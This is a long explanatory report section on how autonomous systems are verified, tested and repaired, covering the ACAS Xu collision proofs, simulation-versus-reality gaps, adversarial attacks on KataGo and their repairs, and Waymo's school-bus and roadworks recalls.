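Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove safety for the full range of speeds and directions for which the designers had trained the networks. They started from collisions and worked backwards, which leaves far fewer states to check:

1. They divided all possible near-collisions into 1,267,200 small sets, according to the aircraft's relative position, heading and speeds, the last advisory, and whether the aircraft had been at different altitudes.
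2. For each set, they computed exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the last advisory.
3. They rounded those earlier states to a grid, ran the networks on them, and kept only the states in which the networks would have given that advisory.
4. They repeated the last two steps until no states were left, which proves that the collision cannot happen, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart. That is beyond the system's range, so an encounter can begin there.

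Rounding the inputs turns the networks back into a table with a finite number of entries. A program can then run the networks on each entry instead of analyzing their weights, so the method works for networks of any size or type. However, a proof holds only for a system that rounds its inputs the same way. Rounding might also cause a collision that wouldn't otherwise happen, so Bak and Tran replayed the collisions they found on the original networks. If a collision disappeared, they used finer rounding and tried again.

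The proof failed within a minute, and the collisions also occurred with the original networks. In the most worrying one, an intruder flying at 1,100 feet per second approaches from behind a drone flying at 114 feet per second. Their starting positions and speeds suggest they would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if neither had turned. But the system commanded a right turn and kept the drone turning, and 54 seconds later the aircraft were 254 feet apart.

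Another collision points to a bug in how the networks receive the intruder's direction. Shortly before the end, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right one, just as the intruder passed directly behind the drone. The direction is given as an angle, which jumps from −180 to 180 degrees at that point, so a tiny movement changed the input by nearly 360 degrees.

Random testing would have found some collisions, but not the full range. Bak and Tran found about 17 collisions in 1.5 million random encounters at equal altitude. Even after 150 million encounters, no collision involved a drone flying faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 882.

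Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, ideal turns, instant obedience to every advisory, constant speeds and an intruder that flies straight. Real flights violate these assumptions, which would weaken a proof of safety. The collisions Bak and Tran found are stronger evidence against the networks, however, because they happened under conditions easier than real flight. The networks were part of a research prototype and compressed an early version of the ACAS Xu tables, so the result does not show that the fielded system has these faults.

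When Bak and Tran limited the drone to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they did get a proof for the rounded system, in 32 minutes. The proof still assumes that the intruder never turns. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) simulated random encounters with the original networks over the full range of speeds. Collisions were roughly 50 to 75 times as frequent when the intruder flew in a constant turn as when it flew straight. They judged that the tools of the time could not verify the whole closed loop, even with a straight-flying intruder.

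### Three assumptions behind the proofs

Other proofs about autonomous machines depend on similar conditions. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, identify three assumptions that limit what verification can establish:

- The system knows the relevant facts about its surroundings, such as the positions of all obstacles, at least within a known error.
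- The designers have a complete model of what every agent might do in each situation, including agents they do not control.
- The equations of motion are accurate enough to predict how each action affects the quantities that matter for safety.

Aircraft can measure each other's positions, and they turn fairly predictably, so the weakest assumption for ACAS Xu is about what the intruder will do. For a delivery robot on a crowded pavement, the assumptions about sensing, motion and the behaviour of others may all be wrong.

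Fulton and colleagues still think it is too early to be pessimistic about proofs. They consider a purely statistical safety case intractable, partly because even a slight modification to the system would require new evidence. They propose that the machine keep checking its modelling assumptions while it operates. It is less clear what the machine should do when it finds a mismatch. They suggest that it learn a corrected model and derive new safety rules from it, but have tried this only in exploratory experiments.

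### Why cameras are the hardest case

To prove that a camera-guided car never hits a pedestrian, engineers would need to define the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. No formula defines that set, because a pedestrian may be crouching, carrying a mattress or half hidden behind a van. Verification tools can prove that small changes to one photograph do not alter a network's output, but a person has to label that photograph, and the proof does not cover images of other pedestrians.

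Fulton and colleagues avoided the problem in an Atari game by using stored pictures to locate objects and then blocking unsafe moves. This is feasible in a game because a character such as the coyote looks much the same each time it appears. They acknowledge that their method does not make the recognition step reliable.

Another approach leaves the camera out of the proof. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies it to an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway. A network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading, and a simple controller then steers left, right or straight on. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and 35 degrees of the line's direction.

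The researchers divided positions and headings into ranges, three of each in the simplest version. They checked that the aircraft is safe if every estimate is correct. Then they allowed the estimates to be wrong in any way and used a program to compute which sequences of estimates would still keep the aircraft safe. The resulting condition is the "assumption" in the paper's title. The program finds the weakest such assumption, so it doesn't rule out any sequence unnecessarily.

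This gives the network a specification that does not involve images. Suppose the aircraft is to the right of the line and pointing further right. The specification then allows any of three estimates, two of which are wrong, because all three make the controller turn left.

Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that a real camera and network meet the condition, so they propose a monitor that tracks the estimates and stops the system if a sequence of them breaks the condition. In their analysis, the chance that the monitor would intervene approached 100% as runs grew longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. Operators would therefore get a safety guarantee but have to accept interruptions. The guarantee still depends on a simplified model of how the aircraft moves, and on the aircraft being able to stop safely.

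### How often simulated and real tests agree

Simulators can include the camera, so testers do not need a formula for "pedestrian", but the simulated images must affect the policy in the same way as real ones. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) tested this with a small car on indoor tracks and a simulated copy of both. One driving system was a neural network that had learned to steer from real camera images. The other detected obstacles with a depth sensor and planned a path around them.

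The researchers also tried two mixtures of simulation and reality. In one, the real car drove on the track but received entirely simulated sensor data. In the other, it received real sensor data with simulated obstacles inserted. A run failed if the car left the track or hit an obstacle.

| Failed runs | Reality | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, only obstacles simulated |
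|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy obstacles, camera system | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy obstacles, depth system | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard obstacles, camera system | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard obstacles, depth system | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room, camera system | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room, depth system | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

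With hard obstacles, the simulation results were a false alarm for the camera system and gave false confidence in the depth system. In the unfamiliar room, they gave false confidence in the camera system. Sensing was the main cause of these errors. When the researchers gave the depth system's planner the exact positions of the obstacles, the system did not fail in reality or in simulation. The simulated car also travelled 30% too far for a given throttle setting, but this mattered less.

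These experiments used a toy-sized car and few runs, and the simulator's graphics were not fully realistic. The researchers expect similar problems, though not necessarily as large, with full-size cars and industrial simulators. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, also reported that a simulator can be adequate for testing planning or control but unsuitable for testing perception.

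### Why a high correlation is not enough

Studies of general-purpose robot policies report much better agreement, but they usually test whether the policies that do best in simulation also do best in reality. *RoboWorld* (2026) took its policies and starting conditions from RoboArena, a benchmark that ranks robot policies by real trials, and replaced the real surroundings with a learned simulator. Across eight policies, the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.989, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. *WorldComposer* (2026) reported a correlation of 0.91 for four types of policy on three tasks.

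A simulator's results can correlate perfectly with real ones and still give the wrong failure rate. If a simulator halved every policy's failure rate, the correlation would be 1, but a policy that fails once in 500 episodes would appear to fail once in 1,000. Measured biases go in both directions. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points below the real ones, with one exception, although comparisons between policies held up. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found slightly higher scores in simulation than in reality. Either simulator could help a developer choose the better of two policies, but a regulator who has set a maximum failure rate would need to know the size of the bias.

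The data in such studies also come from common failures. *PolaRiS* (2025) used 20 real runs per policy in each of six environments. If a policy succeeds in 10 of 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 27% to 73%. Samples this small cannot show whether a simulator reproduces a failure that happens once in 100,000 episodes.

### How supporters of models reply

Engineers can deliberately include pessimistic assumptions in a model. Sheikhi and Bak propose versions of the ACAS Xu problem in which a weak turn may be anything from 1.3 to 1.7 degrees per second, reported positions may be off by 100 feet, and the drone may react up to a quarter of a second late. A proof under these conditions applies to the real drone as long as the drone stays within the stated ranges, which engineers can check in flight tests. But the wider the ranges, the harder it is to find a proof,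 and sometimes none exists. For example, no advice can guarantee that the drone and an intruder stay apart if the intruder is faster and may turn towards the drone at every step.

Testers can also validate a simulator against measurements from a test track, as United Nations guidelines recommend, but this shows that the simulator is accurate only under the conditions they measured. For the small car, the simulator was fairly accurate on right turns but made left turns far too tight, with a radius of about 1 metre instead of 1.8. Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that the simulator had been calibrated on right turns. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, combines simulated tests with physical checks, but its procedure allows the simulation to assume ideal perception, even though the small car's simulator was most misleading about perception.

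Finally, auditors can replay simulated failures on hardware, as the teams that attacked the ANYmal robot and the plug-inserting arm did. If the real machine fails too, the failure is not just a fault of the simulator. But replaying failures can expose only false alarms. It would have shown that the small car's camera system could handle the hard obstacles it failed on in simulation, but it would have revealed nothing about the depth system, which had no simulated failures to replay. To find failures that the simulator misses, testers also have to repeat some of the simulated passes on the real machine.

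### What would settle the question for one system

Lambertenghi and colleagues, in their 2026 review, call for benchmarks of paired runs. Testers would run the same version of a system through the same scenarios in simulation and in reality, apply the same criteria, and report all four combinations of results. Suppose they run 500 pairs:

| | Fails in reality | Passes in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 7 | 3 |
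| Passes in simulation | 8 | 482 |

The simulator missed 8 of the 15 real failures, so it would be a poor basis for a release decision, even though the two tests agree in 97.8% of pairs.

Testers can also use the pairs to correct a simulated failure rate. In the simplest version, they add the average difference between real and simulated results:

estimated real rate = simulated rate + (real failures − simulated failures) / number of pairs

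If a much larger set of simulated runs gives a failure rate of 2%, the correction is (15 − 10)/500, or one percentage point, and the estimate is 3%. Its margin of error is about 1.3 points. Counting the 15 real failures alone gives 3% with a margin of 1.5 points, so the simulator narrows the margin only slightly. It would narrow it much more if the simulated and real tests disagreed less often. Running more simulations would not help, because it reduces random error but not the difference between simulator and reality.

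Like road testing, paired runs need very large samples to measure rare failures. By the 3/e rule, testers would need about 300,000 real runs without a failure to show that fewer than one in 100,000 simulated passes is false. They can get more from a limited budget by choosing scenarios close to the boundary between passing and failing, where a small simulator error can change the result. But the simulator and the real machine will disagree more often in these scenarios than in ordinary driving, so testers must report these disagreements separately or reweight them.

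Researchers seldom report evidence of this kind. Of the 235 studies in the review, 179 tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Only three measured all four things the review looked for: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Even those measurements may not show whether an error in the simulated sensor data changed a test result.

Engineers can test a proof's assumptions directly by measuring sensor errors, delays and turn rates and checking that they stay within the ranges the proof covers. The evidence from these measurements, like that from comparing a simulator with the real machine, applies to the versions tested. If developers retrain the policy or update the simulator, the simulator and the machine may disagree in new places, and testers will have to repeat at least some of the comparisons.

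## Do repaired weaknesses stay repaired?

An audit is most useful to a developer who can fix the weaknesses it finds. Optimists treat every failure as training data and expect a policy that learns from its failures to eventually have no weaknesses left. Sceptics expect retraining to fix the cases in the audit report but leave similar ones behind, so that the next audit finds as many as the last. Experiments on simulated and real robots support both views. A second adversary could not topple the retrained ANYmal, but a second adversary beat the retrained runner at least as often as the first had.

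A later update can also undo a repair or break something that used to work, which engineers call a regression. Regressions matter a great deal for cars because developers may replace the software several times a year.

### A rule that held

The most thorough tests of repairs come from the board game Go. KataGo, a free program that learned by playing against itself, plays far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores the most promising continuations. The more steps it searches per move, the better it plays.

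Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, used black-box access to train adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo. The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go, then passed too and won. This adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

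The researchers fixed this with a hand-written rule that stops KataGo from passing until a pass can no longer change the result. The repaired program was about as strong as before, and the next adversary won no games by the passing trick. The rule works like a small runtime safeguard. It could remove the weakness completely because the researchers knew exactly when a pass is safe.

They then attacked the repaired program and found a different weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then captures the whole ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first, as an amateur would, but it underestimates the danger until too late. This adversary won over 97% of games against the original KataGo searching 4,096 steps per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. The adversary otherwise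 plays poorly and loses to amateurs.

### Training on known attacks

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by retraining the network. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's practice games began from hand-written positions containing such rings. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found other versions of the trick. The retrained network stopped losing to the original adversary.

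Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained the old adversary further against the retrained network. The adversary's win rate rose from 0% to 92% with only a slight change to its strategy.

Wu kept training KataGo on such positions while the researchers kept attacking it. At 4,096 search steps per move, the ring attacks trained against each version won 47% of games against the May 2023 network, 65% against the December 2023 network and 75% against the May 2024 network. These figures provide no evidence that the repair was catching up, but they don't show that KataGo was getting easier to beat either, because the adversaries had different amounts of training.

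Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that does not use rings. It gets KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board stops KataGo from taking a stone back. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 search steps, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

Anyone who had kept an old adversary could attack a new version with relatively little computation. Adapting an earlier adversary to the May 2024 network took about 290 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), while KataGo had trained for about 8,000 GPU-days since December. Auditors of cars and robots could also save effort by keeping their adversaries and training them further against each new release.

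### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Retraining on a fixed list of positions may fail because the list is too short. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried alternating between attack and repair. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo until it beat the latest adversary, with 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. They then trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo.

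In each round, the network soon won over 95% of games against the adversary it was training against, and it also beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. To test the final network against a new adversary, the researchers took a very early version of the original one, from before it had learned the ring attack, and trained it against the final network without access to the networks from earlier rounds. This adversary learned a new form of the ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 steps.

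That adversary used 1,401 GPU-days of computation, less than 5% of the roughly 28,300 used by the network it beat. But about 21,700 of the network's GPU-days had gone into learning Go in the first place. The attacks and repairs took the other 6,600, so breaking the repair took about a fifth as much computation as making it.

The repair also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. When both programs searched 4,096 steps, the unrepaired network from 2022 won 66% of its games against the repaired one.

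### A different kind of network

KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local way of judging whether stones are safe, which would fail on large rings. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on a transformer, an architecture that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that the program reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 steps, and it won two of three games against professionals.

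The transformer had the same weakness, so the convolutional design is not the cause. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 steps. An adapted adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 steps. The researchers suspect training by self-play, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its misjudgements.

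The table shows results for the original network and each repair.

| Network attacked | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's computation, as a share of the network's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Original, 2022 | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Trained on attack positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
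| Trained on attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, new adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds, final adversary of the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The repairs did help when the network searched deeply. The new adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round network at 512 search steps won only 4% at 4,096. The original adversary had won 97% against the unrepaired network at 4,096 steps. Another new adversary also failed against deep search. The researchers could beat the nine-round network at that depth only with the adversary from the ninth round, which had taken five times as much training. At low search, though, the repaired network was beaten sooner than the original had been.

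In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust, and that the obstacle is producing enough different ones. This supports more auditing, although nobody knows how many attacks would be enough.

### How far Go resembles driving or flight

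Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should be easy to defend. KataGo plays much better than people, while many robots are worse than people at their tasks. The adversary can only place stones or pass, whereas a car has to cope with anything that might appear on a road. The weakness was also known in advance, and people can learn to avoid it in minutes. The researchers argue that if repairs fail under these conditions, weaknesses will be even harder to repair in more open-ended settings.

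Other differences make Go a harsher test than driving. The adversary was trained to beat KataGo, with unlimited practice against an exact copy, whereas most road users try to avoid crashes. A repair can also make a car's failures rarer without eliminating them, and win rates against an adversary don't measure that reduction. Finally, a car can slow down or stay off certain roads when its software is uncertain, while KataGo has to play whatever position it has reached.

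Go is a closer comparison for machines that someone might attack deliberately. Human experts have learned to carry out several of these attacks by hand, so an attacker would not need a computer once the weakness was known.

The way the repairs failed is the finding that applies most readily to other systems. Nearly all the successful attacks used rings of stones, which varied in size, position or the stones inside in ways a human player would consider unimportant. Training on some rings did not teach the network to handle others. Similarly, developers who train a self-driving car on a hundred layouts of traffic cones cannot be sure it will handle the next one.

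### The school-bus recall

Waymo's driverless taxis offer a test of repairs outside the laboratory. In the United States, drivers generally must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, close to children getting off.

Waymo described the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. The feature responsible, which keeps the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, had caused no such problem before the release.

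This was a regression that was hard to catch by testing the parts separately. The old feature was useful, and the new prediction method may have been better on average. The failure appeared only when the two interacted near a stopped school bus. An audit of the July software would not have revealed it, and rerunning old failures would have helped only if one of them involved a car waiting for a bus.

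Waymo dates the first known incident to 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents, and the company installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall on 10 December, reporting 12 traffic citations and no collisions. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*, the company said the November updates had made its cars better than human drivers in this respect.

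### After the fix

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency had found that most of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo completed its fix. NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin school district has documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's public schools have documented six.

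Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post interpreting the agency's document. A query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it does not mean the agency has found that the fix failed.

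The later incidents show that the fix did not end the problem. But the fact that most incidents came after the fix is weaker evidence against it than it sounds, because far more time passed after the fix than before it. Suppose there was one incident a week for the nine weeks between the release of the faulty software and the fix, and one every three weeks for the 35 or so school weeks since. That makes nine incidents before the fix and about twelve after, so most would have come after it even though it had cut the weekly rate by two-thirds. The rate per mile would have fallen further, because the fleet has also grown. Outsiders cannot calculate the real rates because NHTSA has kept the total count confidential.

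At least one of them had a different immediate cause. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with no one inside was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car's software sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

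In this case, the car had stopped correctly, but its human safeguard gave the wrong answer. The same failure could happen even if the driving software were repaired perfectly, and an auditor who tested only the software would miss it. An audit of the repair therefore has to include the remote staff, the wording of the questions they receive and the video they see. The NTSB is still investigating the cause.

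It has not been established that a learned component caused the original fault or the later incidents. In its filing, Waymo attributes the original fault to changes in a prediction method but does not describe that method as a neural network, and NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents. The case is evidence about repairs to a complex driving system, of which learned networks may be only a part.

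### Four attempts to deal with closed lanes

Waymo has had more trouble with roadworks on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains the company's account of events up to June, and later reports describe what followed.

| Date in 2026 | Failure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned roadworks | Limits on freeway driving until Waymo had improved how cars detect and respond to closures |
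| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | New limits on freeway driving, a recall of 3,871 vehicles, and new software on all driverless cars by 29 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Software update on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered closed lanes | Withdrawal from freeways and a second recall |

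The June software was supposed to recognise roadworks better, give them priority over other hazards and slow the car when it might be among them. Waymo also gave remote staff more ability to help. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the next update, on 6 November, was meant to reduce cars' exposure to closed lanes. The three further incidents happened three days later.

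California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), citing the recall documents, reports that the November recall, 26E086, covered 4,488 vehicles. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, the figure from the June recall. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the October and November incidents and is still working on a permanent repair.

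This clearly resembles what happened in Go. Each repair dealt with some closures, and the cars then failed at others. Nobody was searching for these failures, so the objection that KataGo's adversaries were unrealistically determined does not apply. But the failures were rare. At more than 4 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would have driven about 23 million miles between 1 October and 9 November, so the 11 incidents amount to roughly one per 2 million miles. The rate per freeway mile was higher, and the rate per encounter with roadworks was much higher. Without those two rates from before and after June, nobody outside the company can tell whether the June repair failed completely or removed most of the problem.

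Waymo filed another recall on the same day in November because its cars did not always stay stopped when a police officer was directing traffic by hand. The company had reportedly installed an update for that fault before filing. It is too early to know whether the fix will last.

Withdrawing from freeways is a different kind of repair, because it keeps the cars out of dangerous conditions and leaves the policy unchanged. Waymo did something similar after its cars drove into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA, the company tightened the weather limits on operation and updated the cars' maps while it developed a permanent fix. Such a limit works whether or not retraining generalises, but only if the company recognises the excluded conditions in time, which is easy for a freeway and harder for a flood. The limit also loses the company business, so the company is under pressure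 to lift it as soon as a software repair looks good enough.

### How to test a repair

Rerunning the failures that a developer has just fixed is weak evidence that the repair will hold. The repaired KataGo passed that test against the original adversary but lost to an adapted one. Settling the disagreement over repairs therefore requires a team that did not design the repair to audit the repaired policy afresh.

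The team would attack both the old version and the repaired one, and would need the same access and budget for each. It would first adapt the adversary that found the original failures, to test whether the repair covers close variants. It would also train new adversaries from scratch, preferably without knowing what the developer had changed, because an adversary that starts from the old attack may never find a different one. If the new adversaries need a hundred times as many episodes to make the repaired policy fail as the old one, the repair gives real but incomplete protection, whereas if they need about the same number, it has fixed only the failures already found.

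The team should also measure ordinary performance, because both the nine-round KataGo and the retrained runner got worse at normal play. A car that brakes for every traffic cone might pass an audit of how it handles roadworks but cause rear-end collisions.

For machines already in service, the useful figure is failures per encounter with the dangerous situation. Waymo or NHTSA could publish how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars encountered before and after November 2025, and how many they passed illegally. They would need to count buses that the software failed to recognise, perhaps using cameras on the buses, because the cars' own logs could omit these worst cases.

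Routine updates need checking too. The school-bus fault came with a routine release and reached the road about a month after the release date. A developer who updates software often cannot commission a full audit every time, but could train the stored adversaries against each release before it goes out, and commission new searches whenever a change affects how the car predicts or responds to other road users.

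## Which failures each method catches and misses

Developers can't do unlimited auditing, verification and testing, so they need to know which failures each method is likely to catch. The table compares the methods when applied competently to a finished policy. Auditors have black-box access, while verifiers can also read the weights.

| Failure | Vulnerability audit | Formal verification | Statistical testing | Runtime safeguard |
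|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare but natural conditions | Likely to find them if milder failures point the way | Covers them if they lie in the modelled set | Finds and measures them if the sample is large enough | Works if the monitor reacts in time |
| Deliberate interference | Finds what the adversary's permitted actions can cause | Can rule out harm from small, bounded interference | Mostly misses it | Works unless the interference also fools the monitor |
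| Bounded sensor noise | Finds harmful examples | Settles the matter around chosen observations | Measures the average effect | Helps if the monitor has its own sensors |
| Hidden triggers | Misses most isolated ones | Can exclude them in small networks | Misses nearly all | Can block the dangerous action |
| Errors that build up over a long run | Finds them if episodes are long enough | Can exclude them for small controllers | Finds them if episodes are long enough | Works if the monitor measures the drift |
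| A rule missing from the specification | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| A wrong model of the world | Exposes it only on hardware | Misses it | Exposes it only in real tests | Can detect measurements outside the assumed range |
| Conditions that change after release | Misses them until someone repeats the audit | Does not cover them | Detects them late, from fleet data | Works if the monitor recognises the change |
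| Faults in other software, hardware or human support | Finds them only if the test includes those parts | Usually leaves them out | Finds common ones in tests of the whole system | Works for the faults its designers planned for |

### Failures in the policy's behaviour

Random testing finds a failure only as often as it occurs, whereas a proof covers a one-in-a-billion state as fully as any other. An audit is good at finding rare failures when milder ones point towards them, as they did for the simulated humanoid. When failures are common, guiding the search mainly makes the findings more relevant. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) compared guided and random searches of software that predicts an aircraft's path, with 5,000 episodes each. Both found failures early, but those found by the guided search were about ten times as likely to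 occur.

Deliberate interference is harder to sample because the person responsible chooses the moment. *Testing Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Large-Language Models* (Zheng, Mok et al., 2024) mentions "pedestrian scams", in which people throw themselves in front of cars to extort money from drivers. A test that samples ordinary traffic will seldom include one. An auditor can train an adversary, within stated limits, to step out at the worst moment. A verifier can prove that small changes to an observation won't cause harm, but can't prove that a car will avoid a person who jumps out half a metre ahead. An emergency brake works whether or not the pedestrian stepped out on purpose, but it fails if an attacker has blinded its sensor.

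Verification is the most conclusive method for bounded sensor noise, but it covers only single decisions. Engineers who verify regions around 500 chosen observations have no guarantee outside those regions. Testing with random noise in a simulator measures the average effect on whole episodes, while adversarial testing can find harmful patterns that random noise seldom produces. Neither kind of testing can show that no harmful pattern exists.

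Hidden triggers are the hardest failures to find by querying a policy, because an auditor without clues may have to try nearly every place where one could be. A runtime safeguard can block the resulting action even if no one has found the trigger, provided its monitor can measure the danger.

Tests that end too soon miss errors that build up over time. For instance, a lane-keeping car that drifts two centimetres a second looks safe in every ten-second episode. Proofs are harder to extend to long runs than tests are. A monitor that measures the distance to the lane edge can catch the drift however long it takes.

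### Failures in what people assumed

All four methods miss a failure if the rule against it was never written down, because each one relies on a specification. If the specification doesn't say that a delivery robot must not block wheelchair ramps, a robot that blocks them still passes. Fisher and colleagues note that people tend to leave out rules that are obvious to a human operator. An air traffic control program could satisfy a rule to keep aircraft apart by grounding them all, which would defeat the rule's purpose.

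Fisher and colleagues suggest starting from the licence a person would need for the same job. Engineers list what the licensing test covers, then what it leaves out because people are assumed to do it anyway, such as a pilot noticing that a wing has come off. Zheng and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to turn the Texas traffic handbook into simulated scenarios. In these scenarios, one driving system failed to stop at a stop sign, another hit the vehicle in front, and a third did not respond to a pedestrian crossing the road. Scenarios based on a handbook can test written rules well but can miss the courtesies that drivers learn from one another.

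*Finding Unknown Unknowns using Cyber-Physical System Simulators (Extended Report)* (2025) proposes searching a simulator for unusual behaviour without any specification. This may show engineers something they had not thought to forbid, but a person still has to recognise it as wrong.

An audit, a proof and even a million simulated episodes can all miss the same failures if they rely on the same wrong model of the system or its environment. For example, proofs about ACAS Xu that assume the intruder flies straight do not cover an intruder that turns. Only hardware tests or a monitor on the real machine can expose such errors.

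Evidence can also go out of date. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop with 30 participants, warns that an environment the designers did not foresee can invalidate earlier results. New laws or changing social expectations may also force engineers to revise the properties they check. Fleet data show a change only after it has affected the machines, so until then protection depends on a monitor that detects unfamiliar conditions.

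When a policy changes, *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) suggests that developers can compare the old and new versions with the kind of search used to compare ACAS X with TCAS. Verifiers may soon be able to make similar comparisons routinely. According to Ladner and colleagues, the new problem format in their 2026 competition can express properties of several networks at once. Engineers could use it to check whether an updated network ever turns left where the old one turned right.

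Faults elsewhere in the system can cause an accident even if the policy is perfect, as when a remote assistant wrongly told a stopped Waymo car that there was no active school bus. Testers find such faults only if their tests include the people and equipment involved. A safeguard must not depend on the part it covers, so one design for a nuclear inspection robot, described in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, keeps the safety system physically separate from the control system.

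### An invented example with 100,000 episodes

Suppose a developer has a delivery robot with four faults and can afford 100,000 simulated episodes. The robot and all its figures are invented.

| Fault | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Falls off a kerb once in 100,000 episodes | Random testing with the whole budget | 63% chance of seeing a fall |
| The same fault | Guided audit that raises the rate a hundredfold | First fall expected within about 1,000 episodes |
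| Misbehaves in one of a million equally likely states | Testing 100,000 different states | 10% chance of finding it |
| Turns towards an obstacle because of sensor noise | Verifying 500 chosen observations | A definite answer around those observations only |
| Blocks wheelchair ramps, which no rule forbids | Any | Never reported as a failure |

If a policy falls in one of every 100,000 episodes on average, the chance of seeing no fall in 100,000 test episodes is 0.99999^100,000, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of seeing at least one. The guided audit takes 1,000 episodes on average to find a fall, and about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

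The developer can use both methods, and a small audit is worth including when it can use the same simulator. Suppose the audit gets 10,000 episodes and random testing gets 90,000. If the audit raises the rate a hundredfold, it is almost certain to find the fall. If its clues are wrong and it finds nothing, the random tests still have a 59% chance of finding the fall, only four percentage points lower than with all 100,000 episodes. A clean result from the random tests would also support nearly the same limit on the failure rate, one in 30,000 instead of one in 33,000.

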